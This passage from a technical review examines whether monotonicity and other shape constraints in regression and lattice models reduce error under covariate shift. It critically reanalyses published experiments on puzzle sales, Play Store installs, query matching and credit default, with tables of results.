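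In the example, rare houses are 30 times as common in the shifted data as in the training data. Theorists use such ratios to measure covariate shift. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) studies kernel models using the average squared ratio and an alternative called the transfer exponent. The choice of measure matters because, for two bell curves with the same centre and different widths, the average squared ratio can be finite while the transfer exponent is infinite. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, for functions of a given regularity, the best achievable error rate depends on the two input distributions only through a "transfer function" computed from them. No comparable theorem seems to exist on how much monotonicity or concavity improves the error rate under covariate shift.

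The calculation assumes that the relation between features and price stays the same. Monotone rules are still guaranteed to hold under some changes to that relation. *Shape-restricted transfer learning analysis for generalized linear regression models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) considers new data in which a case's chance of being included depends only on its outcome, as it would if an estate agency preferred expensive houses. For a standard family of statistical models, the paper proves that the expected outcome in the new data is a non-decreasing function of the expected outcome in the old data. If expected price never fell with floor area in the old data, it doesn't fall in the agency's data either. Diminishing returns might not hold, however, because an increasing function can turn a concave curve into a convex one.

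### No strength to tune

Another argument for constraints is that builders usually tune a penalty's strength on held-out data from the training distribution, and that strength may be wrong for shifted data.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, study this problem for ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimising the training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. They used images of handwritten digits and removed more and more digits from the test data. The best λ changed as follows:

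| Digits removed from the test data | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |

Under the last of these shifts, the best λ was negative, which rewards large coefficients instead of penalising them as ordinary regularisation does. Tuning λ on matched data would have given a value of about 1 every time.

Tuning λ on matched data can also give the best λ for shifted data. Patil and colleagues prove this for covariate shift when the true coefficients are random, with no direction favoured over any other. The best λ is then the number of features per training example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which doesn't depend on the test inputs. But they consider such coefficients generally unrealistic.

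A hard shape constraint changes the fit only where the data alone would produce the wrong shape, and only as much as needed to correct it. Unlike a penalty, it has no strength parameter λ to set, so the model builder doesn't have to guess how large the shift will be.

Matched data can also mislead the builder about whether to use the constraint. In the example with 1% rare houses, a builder who validated on matched data would reject a constraint that helps greatly in the new suburb. The argument therefore works only if the builder chooses the constraint from knowledge of the subject. A builder who knows the future mix of houses could reweight the validation data, but only 20 of 2,000 validation houses would be rare, and each would count about 42 times as much as a common one, so a few odd sales could decide the result.

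The constraint removed one tuning problem but left others. Gupta and colleagues still used validation data to choose the number of knots, the number of passes through the training data and the step size. For lattice ensembles, they also chose the number of tables and the number of features in each.

Sometimes a constraint alone is not enough regularisation. *Convex Regression in Multidimensions* (2020) points out that fitting a convex function by least squares involves no tuning parameters. But the fitted curve can be badly wrong at the edge of the data. *On Univariate Convex Regression* (2016) proves that if the true curve starts by falling, the chance that the fit is too high at the left edge by some fixed percentage does not go to zero as the number of examples grows. *Overfitting Reduction in Convex Regression* (2024) proves a similar result for several features.

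Convexity only constrains slopes relative to their neighbours. Each slope must be at least as large as the one to its left, but the first slope has no left neighbour, so a few noisy points can make it extremely steep. In a model of house prices with diminishing returns in floor area, the same problem affects the smallest houses, where nothing limits how steeply the price rises. For the largest houses, the slope must lie between zero and the slope just before it.

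*A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* (2015) deals with the problem by capping the slope. The model builder then has to tune the cap, which again sets the strength of the regularisation.

### A guarantee for monotone fits

The selection argument doesn't prove that imposing a true rule will lower the error of a particular model. For monotonicity in one feature, a theorem comes closer. Let y₁, …, yₙ be a model's predictions at n increasing values of the feature. Isotonic projection, the operation that corrected the calibrator's heights earlier, replaces them with the closest non-decreasing sequence, iso(y), again measured by squared differences. Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, prove that for any two sequences x and y,

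maxᵢ |iso(x)ᵢ − iso(y)ᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

Let x be the true values. If they never decrease, projection leaves them unchanged, so iso(x) = x. By the inequality, projecting the predictions then never raises their largest error. If the true values dip by at most ε, projection can raise the largest error by at most ε.

The proof uses the fact that projection averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. Yang and Barber show that the guarantee holds for a measure of error exactly when replacing two neighbouring errors with their average never increases that measure. The largest error meets this condition, as do the mean absolute error and the mean squared error if every point counts equally.

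However covariate shift distributes the test data over the n points, the mean absolute error cannot exceed the largest error, and it equals the largest error if all the test data fall on the worst point. Since projection never increases the largest error, it never increases the mean absolute error under the worst possible shift.

A constraint can still increase error under a particular shift. Suppose the true values at two points are (0, 0) and the model predicts (1, 0). The predictions decrease, so projection replaces both with 0.5, which introduces an error at the second point.

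| | Predictions (1, 0) | After projection (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error, test data split equally | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error, all test data on the second point | 0 | 0.25 |

The two predictions are in the wrong order, but the predictions alone don't show which one to correct, so projection moves both and makes the accurate one worse. In this example, projection increases the error whenever more than 75% of the test data fall on the second point.

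Projection can also increase the error when the imbalance is smaller. If 60% of the test data fall on the second point and the model predicts (3, 2), the mean squared error is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. Projection changes the predictions to (2.5, 2.5) and raises the error to 6.25. With any unequal weights on the two points, projection makes some predictions worse.

A builder who knows the test mix can solve the problem by weighting the squared differences by that mix. With 90% of the test data on the second point, weighted projection turns (1, 0) into (0.1, 0.1) and cuts the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.01. If the truth is monotone, weighted projection never raises the mean squared error for the mix it was designed for, but the future mix is often unknown.

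Enforcing some simpler rules cannot increase error under any covariate shift. *Shape-Enforcing Operators for Point and Interval Estimators* (2018) studies operations that force an estimate to obey a rule, including clipping it to a known range. If prices cannot be negative, replacing a prediction of −€20,000 with zero brings it closer to the truth and changes no other prediction. Because clipping cannot increase the error at any point, it cannot increase the average error for any mix of points. A monotonicity correction changes several predictions together and can increase the error at some points, so it can increase the average error for some mixes.

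Yang and Barber's theorem covers a finished set of predictions at fixed points. Lattice models and monotone networks impose the constraint during training, on parameters that each affect predictions at many inputs, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

When the yᵢ are noisy observations instead of a model's predictions, isotonic projection fits a curve to them, and Yang and Barber bound its error at each point. Take 1,000 house sales in order of floor area, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of €10,000. With 95% probability, the fitted price of every house exceeds the average true price of the m houses starting with that one and going up in floor area by at most about €58,000/√m, for every m for which there are enough houses. In the middle of the data, where m can be 100, the margin is €5,800. The fitted price can fall below the average true price of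 the m houses ending with that one by at most the same margin.

There is no larger house to compare the largest one with, so m can only be 1 and the limit on overpricing is €58,000. The limit on underpricing is much tighter if slightly smaller houses have similar true prices. If the largest house happened to sell cheaply, smaller houses with higher prices pull its fitted value up. If it sold for too much, its price doesn't violate the constraint, so the fit keeps the error. A model that extends the curve at a constant level would then overprice every larger house that is otherwise similar, unless true prices rise enough to reach the fitted value.

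## What did the first tests of monotone and diminishing-returns models show?

Google's researchers published the first tests between 2016 and 2018. Shape constraints often reduced error, usually only slightly, but the tests don't show that they reduced it more under distribution shift. The 2020 paper cites Canini and colleagues and You and colleagues for the claim, but both groups tested monotone models on shifted data without an unconstrained counterpart. In 2018, Gupta and colleagues found improvements of similar size on shifted and matched data.

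### Tests on other countries

Canini and colleagues trained models to decide whether a web page should show a particular visual element. The models used 29 features, and the product team wanted the prediction to be monotone in 21 of them. The 88,715 training examples were mostly difficult cases. One test set was a random sample from the same pool, and the other was a uniform sample of all cases from a larger set of countries.

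They compared a monotone lattice ensemble with a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random parts of the data. They trained each model ten times and reported the average accuracy:

| Model | Matched test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 75.23% | 90.51% |
| Monotone lattice ensemble | 75.18% | 91.15% |

Both models did better on the shifted data because it contained fewer difficult cases. They did equally well on the matched data, but the monotone ensemble made about 420 fewer mistakes on the 65,372 shifted examples. This result is expected if the claim is right. Easy cases were rare in training and common in the shifted test, so a model that behaves sensibly where it has seen few examples should have an advantage on the shifted data.

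However, the two models differ in much more than monotonicity. A forest predicts in steps, while a lattice interpolates smoothly, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a smooth model with no monotonicity constraint can lose less performance under shift than boosted trees. Canini and colleagues did not compare the lattice ensemble with an unconstrained version.

They made that kind of comparison only on Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Making a single lattice monotone in four features, including education and weekly hours, lowered its training accuracy from 86.34% to 86.29% and raised its test accuracy from 84.96% to 85.36%. This is what one expects from regularisation. But the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result is not evidence about distribution shift.

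In two more experiments, they trained on older examples and tested on recent ones, so the test data was shifted. In one, the monotone ensemble was 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points more accurate than a random forest, but they again did not compare it with an unconstrained ensemble. In the other, every model was monotone in the same features, because they were comparing ways of dividing the features among small tables.

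The conference's reviewers noticed some of these gaps. One found the results in the paper by Canini and colleagues "not very convincing" and pointed out that gradient boosting exceeded 86% on Adult, more than any model in the paper. Another wanted the researchers to repeat the time split with a sliding window, so the result wouldn't depend on a single period.

You and colleagues trained models to classify what users wanted, using 49 features, 19 of them monotone. The 241,325 training examples came from the United States and the 176,792 test examples from 20 other countries. All five models compared were monotone in the same features. Their accuracy was 1.4 to 2.2 points lower abroad than on American validation data, so monotone models also lose accuracy under shift. Without an unconstrained model, we can't tell whether the constraint reduced the loss. The model that did best abroad, at 72.59%,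 ranked third on the American data.

### Puzzle sales

In the 2018 paper, Gupta and colleagues ran the first test under distribution shift that varied the constraints but kept the same kind of model. They predicted how many copies of a wooden jigsaw puzzle would sell in six months from its average star rating, number of reviews and average review length. Business experts expected sales to rise with the rating, with diminishing returns to the number of reviews and to their length, since the hundredth word of a review matters less than the tenth.

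There were 156 training, 169 validation and 200 test examples. According to Cotter and colleagues, who used the same data a year later, the training, validation and test sets cover consecutive six-month periods, in that order. Most of the puzzles appear in all three sets.

Puzzles collect reviews while they are on sale, so the test data probably contain higher review counts than the training data. Most training examples had between 1 and 15 reviews. In that range, Gupta and colleagues' curves with and without diminishing returns were almost the same, so the constraint mattered mainly for puzzles with more reviews. Demand for puzzles may also have changed, in which case the experiment combines covariate shift with concept shift.

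The table gives the mean squared errors. A calibrated linear model passes each feature through its own calibrator and adds up the results. "All" means every rule the experts expected.

| Model | Constraints | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | None | 2,189 | 5,652 |
| Constrained neural network | Concave | 2,632 | 7,931 |
| Constrained neural network | Concave and increasing | 2,437 | 6,927 |
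| Lattice ensemble | Increasing | 4,457 | 8,838 |
| Lattice ensemble | All | 3,543 | 8,315 |
| Calibrated linear | Increasing | 3,589 | 8,270 |
| Calibrated linear | All | 3,617 | 8,189 |

Adding diminishing returns to models that were already monotone lowered the test error by 6% for the lattice ensembles and 1% for the calibrated linear models. Adding monotonicity to the constrained networks, which were already concave, lowered it by 13%.

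The ordinary neural network, the only unconstrained model, had the lowest error, 18% below that of the best constrained network. One reviewer of the paper by Gupta and colleagues wrote that the other models did "much worse" than this network and that the constraints had some positive effect "but nothing major". The comparison doesn't prove that the constraints did harm, because the networks had different architectures. The constrained networks also had to be jointly concave in the number and length of reviews, a stronger condition than the experts believed, and left star rating unconstrained.

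Even with every constraint, the lattice ensemble had a slightly higher test error (8,315) than an ordinary linear regression that Cotter and colleagues fitted to the same three features (8,221). The calibrated linear model's error was 8,189. Without the constraints, the ensemble did much worse than the linear regression.

With 200 test puzzles, a few of them can determine the outcome of these comparisons. The calibrated linear model's mean squared error fell by 81, or 16,200 when summed over all the puzzles. A drop in its error on a single best-seller from 200 copies to 154 would account for that improvement. The ensemble's total improvement was about 105,000, which would take five such puzzles with errors falling from 200 copies to 138.

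Each test error also comes from one training run. Gupta and colleagues tuned each model's settings on the validation data, then retrained it once and reported the result, to avoid picking the luckiest of many runs. But that one run could itself be lucky or unlucky. When they predicted how people would rate internet domain names, the ordinary network had a test error of 2.00 and the constrained network 0.00219. When they retrained each network 100 times, the ordinary network's error was that high in only 6 runs, and the constrained network's was that low in only 5.

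The networks' results on the puzzles could be equally unrepresentative, including the ordinary network's low error. Lattice models varied much less between runs. On the query-matching task described below, the standard deviation over five retrainings was 0.002 for lattice ensembles and 1.69 for the ordinary network, whose reported error was only 0.668. The ensemble's improvement on the puzzles is therefore less likely to be due to luck in training than to the small number of test examples.

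Cotter and colleagues tried one more constraint on the puzzle data. They expected longer reviews to be more important, so they required that the difference between the predictions for the best and worst star ratings could only widen as a review got longer. This lowered the test error of a monotone lattice network by 9%, from 8,330 to 7,587. It also lowered the training error, from 3,146 to 3,084. A constraint cannot lower the smallest training error a model can reach, so different settings or chance in training must explain the drop in training error, and may also explain some of the improvement in test error.

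### Query matching

The largest experiment in the 2018 paper used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained models to predict how well a search result matched a query, on a scale from 0 to 4. They trained each model once on 1.28 million examples and once on a tenth of them, and tested it on 366,440 other examples.

They wanted the prediction to be monotone in 14 of the 15 features because of prior knowledge and company policy. They also made it concave in the most important feature, a measure of relatedness. That rule came from the data: an unconstrained model's curve for relatedness had shown noisy diminishing returns. The test errors were as follows:

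| Model | Constraints | A tenth of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated linear | None | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Calibrated linear | Monotone | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| Calibrated linear | Monotone and concave | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| Lattice ensemble | Monotone calibrators only | 0.658 | 0.639 |
| Lattice ensemble | Monotone | 0.662 | 0.654 |
| Lattice ensemble | Monotone and concave | 0.661 | 0.654 |

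With a tenth of the data, the two constraints together lowered the calibrated linear model's error by 7%, and most of the reduction came from monotonicity. The true effect may be smaller, since the same constraints lowered the error on the validation data by only 3%, from 0.718 to 0.696.

The full-data results for the unconstrained calibrated linear model are also odd. Its error was 0.715 on the validation data and 0.743 on the test data, a larger gap than one would expect by chance from sets of this size. The monotone version had an error of 0.701 on both. The test error came from a new training run, so the unconstrained model may have trained badly that time.

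Requiring monotonicity raised the lattice ensemble's error by 0.6% with a tenth of the data and by 2.3% with all of it. Gupta and colleagues believe this happened because the model must be monotone even in parts of the feature space with very few examples, which leaves it less freedom to fit the regions where most of the examples are.

This can happen in a lattice because every value in the table affects predictions over a wide area. In the earlier table of house prices, suppose the table fits ordinary houses best when the value for a large central house is €280,000. Monotonicity requires that value to be at least €300,000, the value for a large house far from the centre. The predicted price of a house halfway along both features is the average of the four corners, so raising one corner by €20,000 raises the prediction by €5,000. Training can adjust the other corners to compensate, but the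 fit to ordinary houses is still worse.

Gupta and colleagues considered the loss "a worthwhile trade-off" because the model's inputs in practice don't come from the training distribution, and they wanted to avoid embarrassing errors on unusual inputs. The break-even example used the same reasoning, where accepting a small loss on common houses gave a large gain on rare ones. But their results show only the loss, because the published table includes no error figures for shifted queries. One reviewer of the submitted version mentioned non-IID numbers for this task and found them "much harder to analyze".

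### Was the benefit largest on the shifted data?

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the extra convexity and concavity constraints "provided the most value for the non-IID Puzzles experiment" and either reduced the error or left it unchanged on matched data. In their own results, however, adding concavity raised the calibrated linear model's error from 0.701 to 0.722 with the full query-matching data.

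We can check the first part by comparing the percentage change in test error from adding convexity or concavity in all five experiments. The domain-name models had no monotonicity constraints, and the other models were already monotone. The car experiment predicted monthly sales from price alone, so Gupta and colleagues did not train a separate lattice ensemble for it.

| Task | Training examples | Test data | Calibrated linear | Lattice ensemble |
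|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 109 | Matched | −1.2% | – |
| Puzzle sales | 156 | Shifted | −1.0% | −5.9% |
| Domain names | 1,522 | Matched | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| Wine ratings | 84,642 | Matched | 0.0% | −0.4% |
| Query matching, a tenth | about 128,000 | Matched | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| Query matching, all | 1,282,532 | Matched | +3.0% | 0.0% |

The lattice ensemble improved most on the puzzles, as they concluded. But the calibrated linear model improved by 1.0% on the puzzles and by slightly more in three of the matched tests. For the constrained networks, we can only compare concave models with and without monotonicity. Adding it lowered the error by 13% on the puzzles and by 14% on the matched wine ratings test. So the conclusion depends only on the lattice ensemble's improvement, measured on 200 puzzles.

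The puzzle data allow another rough check, because the validation data came from six months after the training data and the test data from a year after. If constraints help more as the data drift further, the improvement should be larger on the test data. It was for the constrained networks (7% on validation, 13% on test), but for the lattice ensembles it fell from 21% to 6%. With constraints, the calibrated linear model got 1% worse on validation and 1% better on test. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers also used the validation data to choose each model's settings.

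Even if the improvement on the puzzles were reliable, it might reflect less overfitting rather than better handling of the shift, because a flexible model can easily overfit 156 training examples. In 2016, Gupta and colleagues had already found that a constraint could help without a shift. They trained a lattice on 8,000 pairs of business listings to decide whether both described the same business. Removing the monotonicity constraint lowered accuracy on a random test set from 81.9% to 81.4%, a statistically significant difference. They attributed the benefit to the small training set and to regions where even a perfect model would often be wrong. But they had tuned the other settings with the constraint in place, which put the unconstrained version at a disadvantage.

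The puzzle experiment had no matched test set, such as a random sample of puzzles held out from the training period, to distinguish between the two explanations.

*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) reports a later test on a different puzzle dataset, this time with margins of error. A puzzle library wanted to estimate how long a member would keep a borrowed puzzle. The models used the member's five previous loans and type of membership history to predict quantiles, such as the time by which 90% of similar loans would be back. They were trained on 936 examples and tested on the 210 most recent loans, which had more new members than before.

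The measure of error was pinball loss, which for the 90% quantile counts each day by which the estimate is too short nine times as much as each day by which it is too long. Requiring the estimate to rise with past loan times lowered the average loss of a lattice network from 3.281 to 3.046, or 7%, with margins of error of about 0.02. This is firmer evidence of a benefit on shifted data than the 2018 experiment. A random forest for quantiles did about as well without that constraint, at 3.060.

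The same paper tested monotonicity on matched wine data, where requiring predicted quality to rise with price lowered the loss by 1.3%. The benefit was larger on the shifted data, but the wine model had 90 times as many training examples, and a larger training set usually reduces the benefit of regularisation even without a shift.

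## Does the benefit appear on shifted data and vanish on matched data?

In one experiment from their 2020 paper, Gupta and colleagues ran the same prediction task on shifted and matched data, and a set of constraints lowered the error only on the shifted data. But the shifted run had less than a quarter as much training data, and that difference could also explain the result.

### Installs of phone apps

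The task was to predict how many times people had installed an app from Google's Play Store. The store shows installs only in brackets such as "10,000+", so the models predicted the logarithm of the bracket's lower end. They were calibrated lattices with five features: the number of reviews, the average rating, the price, the download size and the age group the app is suitable for.

The dataset had 10,285 rows, one per listed app. For the shifted run, Gupta and colleagues trained on the largest category, "Family", which made up 18% of the rows (about 1,850), and tested on all the other categories. For the matched run, they trained on a random 80% of the rows (about 8,230) and tested on the rest. They also gave the matched models the app's category as a sixth feature.

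The monotone models could not predict fewer installs when reviews or the rating increased, or more installs when the price increased. Some models also had an Edgeworth constraint, which makes reviews matter more when the rating is high. Others had a range dominance constraint, with reviews dominating price and price dominating rating. The table shows each model's mean squared error on the test data and its gain, which is how much lower that error was than the unconstrained model's.

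| Constraints | Shifted error | Matched error | Shifted gain | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.279 | 1.234 | – | – |
| Monotone | 1.276 | 1.236 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| Monotone, Edgeworth | 1.279 | 1.229 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Monotone, range dominance | 1.250 | 1.237 | 0.029 | −0.003 |
| All | 1.252 | 1.246 | 0.027 | −0.012 |

With monotonicity and range dominance, the gain was 0.032 larger on the shifted data than on the matched data. If we treat the published margins of error as independent, the 95% margin for this difference is about ±0.015, so randomness in training or in the splits probably doesn't explain it.

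The gain was small in practical terms. If the logarithms are natural, the root mean squared error on the shifted data corresponds to a factor of 3.10 for the unconstrained model and 3.06 for the constrained model.

Monotonicity alone lowered the error on shifted data by 0.003, which is within the margin of error. The tests on other countries in 2016 and 2017 did not include this comparison. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding range dominance.

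### Where did the improvement come from?

Range dominance has to hold at every input. In the earlier table of house prices, floor area does not dominate closeness to the centre. For a large house far from the centre, varying floor area over its whole range changes the price by €150,000, while varying closeness over its whole range changes it by €200,000.

In the app model, the two dominance rules together require reviews to matter more than price, and price more than rating. This could help because the training data contain little information about price. Lekhwani (2024) analysed what appears to be the same public file and found that only 8% of the apps were paid. If the share is similar among family apps, the shifted run trained on about 150 paid apps. The rules limit how far a few odd apps can distort the model.

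However, Gupta and colleagues did not choose this ranking in advance. They tried range dominance on different pairs of features and reported the rules that worked best. Range dominance requires the model to be monotone in both features, which left only three eligible features and six possible rankings. Even so, picking the best of six can produce a small gain by luck. If they judged the rules by error on the shifted test data, the choice would have inflated the gain there but not on the matched data, which is the pattern in the table.

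In the shifted run, adding range dominance to the monotone model also lowered its training error from 1.198 to 1.189, a drop far larger than the margin of error. As with the puzzle data, the constraint itself cannot explain this drop, so training must have stopped short of the best monotone model. Part of the fall in test error, from 1.276 to 1.250, may therefore be due to training that worked better with the extra constraint, and longer or different training of the monotone model might have achieved that part too.

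### One shift, retrained 100 times

The margins of error on the shifted data are narrow, at most ±0.003 for each model, but they measure only how much the results vary between training runs. Gupta and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the same family apps and tested it on the same other apps, so only the random starting values and the course of training differed. More retraining would narrow the margins, but it wouldn't show whether the constraints help a model trained on games and tested on everything else. Lekhwani's copy of the file has 1,144 rows for games and 844 for tools, so Gupta and colleagues could have repeated the experiment with other training categories.

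The shift also seems to have been mild. By Lekhwani's figures, the average rating is 4.18 for family apps and 4.17 for all apps. Family apps average about 79,000 reviews, compared with 217,000 for all apps, but a few very popular apps such as Facebook account for much of that difference. The models also used the logarithm of the number of reviews, which reduces the effect of extreme values. The unconstrained model's error was only 0.045 higher in the shifted run than in the matched run, even though the shifted run had less training data and one fewer feature.

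The relation between features and installs may also have changed. If people review games more readily than tools, the same number of reviews implies fewer installs for a game. A model trained on one category cannot learn such differences, but the matched models could because they had each app's category as an input. The experiment may therefore combine covariate shift with concept shift.

Repeated rows are a problem for the matched run. Lekhwani found 9,660 different app names in the file's 10,841 rows. Facebook, for example, appears twice with slightly different review counts. If Gupta and colleagues used this version of the file, at least 625 of their 10,285 rows repeat an app already listed. A random split often puts one copy in the training data and another in the test data, which rewards a model for memorising apps and so favours unconstrained models. The effect is probably small, since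 a lattice with six features can't memorise individual apps very well.

### Shift or a small training set?

Gupta and colleagues said the constraints didn't help on the matched data because there was no shift and because "there is more train data", which leaves less need for regularisation. Their experiment changed both the shift and the amount of training data at once.

In the matched run, the unconstrained model's error was 1.232 on the training data and 1.234 on the test data, so it was hardly overfitting and a regulariser had very little to correct. In the shifted run, its error was 1.161 on the training data and 1.279 on the test data. Breaking the monotone rules let it fit the family apps better than the monotone model by 0.037, but this didn't make it more accurate on other categories. It may have fitted noise in a small sample or learned something true only of family apps.

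A rough calculation shows what training-set size could do without any shift. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the part of the error caused by noise in the training data falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose range dominance and monotonicity remove a fixed share of that part. A gain of 0.029 with 1,850 apps would then shrink to

0.029 × 1,850 / 8,230 ≈ 0.007

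with 8,230 apps. The measured gain on the matched data was −0.003 with a margin of about ±0.015, so the matched run could not have distinguished a gain of 0.007 from zero.

The training errors give some reason to doubt that sample size explains everything. In the matched run, the gap between training and test error was 0.002. If that gap is inversely proportional to n, it would be only about 0.009 with 1,850 apps, too small for a regulariser to gain 0.029. But the margin of error allows a gap of about 0.06 at that size. Sample size alone could therefore explain the result, but only if the matched models were overfitting more than they appeared to.

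Other experiments without shift show that constraints can have a better effect when there is less training data. In the 2018 query-matching experiment, for example, the constraints helped more, or did less harm, with a tenth of the data than with all of it.

Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, used much smaller training sets. Their models were Bayesian networks, which store a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that influence it. On five public datasets, including ones on cars' fuel consumption and diabetes, they held out a random third for testing and trained on 1 to 50 examples, with 50 repetitions at each size. Models with monotonicity constraints were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones at nearly every size.

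Altendorf and colleagues report the clearest improvement with fewer than ten examples, but their detailed results are more mixed. With very few examples, the constrained and unconstrained networks often tied. On the fuel data, when the features were divided finely, the constrained networks began to outperform the unconstrained ones as the training set grew. So the benefit does not always shrink with more data, and the 1/n calculation is only a rough guide.

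Keeping the training-set size fixed would separate the two explanations. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real distribution shifts, does roughly this in many of its matched comparisons. It replaces some of the training examples with examples from the test distribution and leaves the test distribution unchanged. In the Play Store experiment, this would mean replacing some of the 1,850 family apps with apps from other categories and testing on the remaining apps from those categories. The small training set would be the likely reason for the gain if the constraints still lowered the error by about 0.029, and the shift would be the likely reason if the gain disappeared.

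No one seems to have published a rerun of this kind, but suitable data exist for other tasks. *R&F-Inventory* (Peng, Bai et al., 2026) provides a dataset on how many people an advertising campaign reaches at different budgets. The outcomes were generated by inserting hypothetical adverts into records from a real system. A higher budget or a longer campaign never reaches fewer people if everything else stays the same, so the monotone rules are known to be true. Researchers could train one model on examples from short campaigns and another on the same number of examples from campaigns of all lengths, then test both on long campaigns.

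### Gains without a shift, and a shift with little gain

Gupta and colleagues' other experiments did not compare shifted with matched data, but they show how large the gains were in each setting. On matched data, a constraint helped most in predicting the daily success rate of climbers on Mount Rainier. The data covered 464 days and had five features, including humidity and month. The researchers gave days without climbers a success rate of zero and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

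The predictions had to be unimodal in humidity and month, meaning that there is one best combination of the two and the predicted success rate never rises along a straight line away from it. The constraint lowered the test error by 10%, from 0.030 to 0.027, and raised the training error from 0.022 to 0.023, as one expects from regularisation. Each test error had a margin of about ±0.002. The idea for the constraint came from looking at the data, so the test days may have influenced it and the true benefit could be smaller.

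The test of user intent had the opposite conditions, with a shift and plenty of training data. Gupta and colleagues trained models to sort search queries into two classes on 300,000 examples from the United States, then tested them on 350,000 from other countries. Each model was an ensemble of 50 lattices, and every model in the main results was monotone in 11 of its 19 features. The researchers chose the additional rules in advance from knowledge of the subject. They averaged the errors over five training runs:

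| Constraints added to monotonicity | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.752 |
| Range dominance | 0.669 | 0.751 |
| Edgeworth | 0.670 | 0.751 |
| Edgeworth and range dominance | 0.673 | 0.750 |
| Trapezoid | 0.686 | 0.764 |
| Trapezoid and range dominance | 0.695 | 0.766 |

The best combination lowered the test error by 0.3%. Because all the models were monotone, the comparison can't show whether monotonicity itself helped abroad.

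The trapezoid constraint raised the test error by 1.6%. It is similar to the Edgeworth constraint but stricter in one respect. In the earlier house model with the neighbourhood's average rating and the number of reviews behind it, the trapezoid constraint prevents more reviews from lowering the price when the rating is the best possible, and from raising it when the rating is the worst possible. The Edgeworth constraint permits either. Gupta and colleagues think the trapezoid constraint did worse because it restricts the calibrators more.

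The trapezoid models also show that a smaller gap between training and test error doesn't necessarily mean a constraint helped. The gap was 0.086 with monotonicity alone, 0.077 with the Edgeworth and dominance constraints, and 0.078 with the trapezoid constraint. The trapezoid constraint reduced the gap almost as much as the useful constraints did, but only because it raised training error more than it raised test error.

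Putting the results in order of training-set size suggests that size may matter at least as much as shift:

| Task | Training examples | Test data | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Rainier, unimodality | 371 | Matched | −10% |
| Play Store, monotonicity and range dominance | 1,850 | Shifted | −2.3% |
| Play Store, monotonicity and range dominance | 8,230 | Matched | +0.2% |
| User intent, Edgeworth and range dominance | 300,000 | Shifted | −0.3% |

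The weekly sales experiment also fits this order. Each training set had about 650 products, and constraints clearly reduced overfitting on matched data. The user-intent result fits less well because the constraints helped slightly despite the large training set, though its baseline was already monotone. The tasks and constraints differ too much for the order to prove anything, but the paper's largest percentage improvement in these figures came on data without a shift.

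### Later comparisons with the training size held fixed

Two studies from 2026 compared constrained and unconstrained models on matched and shifted data without changing the amount of training data. Tan trained networks on simulated risk data and tested the same networks before and after multiplying the exposures by eight. Before the change, a monotone network and two unconstrained ones ranked cases about equally well, with AUCs between 0.852 and 0.854. Afterwards, the monotone network's AUC was 0.815, and the unconstrained networks' AUCs were 0.800 and 0.736. This fits the claim, and a smaller training set cannot explain it. But the data were simulated, and the shift pushed the inputs far from the training data.

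*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* found weaker support in real wildfire records. Monotone constraints on the weather features lowered the score for predicting fire severity by 0.047 on random splits, but by only 0.018 when the test fires came from separate map blocks two degrees wide. With ten-degree blocks, the constraints raised the score by 0.014, but the study treats any difference below 0.022 as too small to interpret. The constraints therefore did less harm under shift but gave no clear benefit.

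## Do constraints help when the test data come from a later period or another population?

Constraints sometimes help, but the largest test on a later period found almost no effect, and the one clear gain came from a small dataset. Constraints had much larger effects, both good and bad, in travel surveys split into cheap and expensive trips. Several other studies that might seem relevant used only random splits.

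### Loans from later years

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measures how monotone constraints affect models that predict whether borrowers will default. Koklev used five public datasets and three boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). For each combination of dataset and library, Koklev trained a constrained and an unconstrained model on the same examples and features, chose their settings from the same list by cross-validation on the training data, and tested them on the same cases.

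Koklev measures how much a constraint worsens a model's score, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score. If the constraint lowers the AUC from 0.700 to 0.693, the score is 1% worse. The benchmark also uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities when default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower Brier scores are better, so for this measure the percentage is how much the constraint raises the score. The table gives the range of these percentages across the three libraries.

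| Dataset | Training examples | Constrained features | Test data | AUC price | Brier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | Matched | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | Matched | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | Matched | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | Matched | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
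| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | Later period | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

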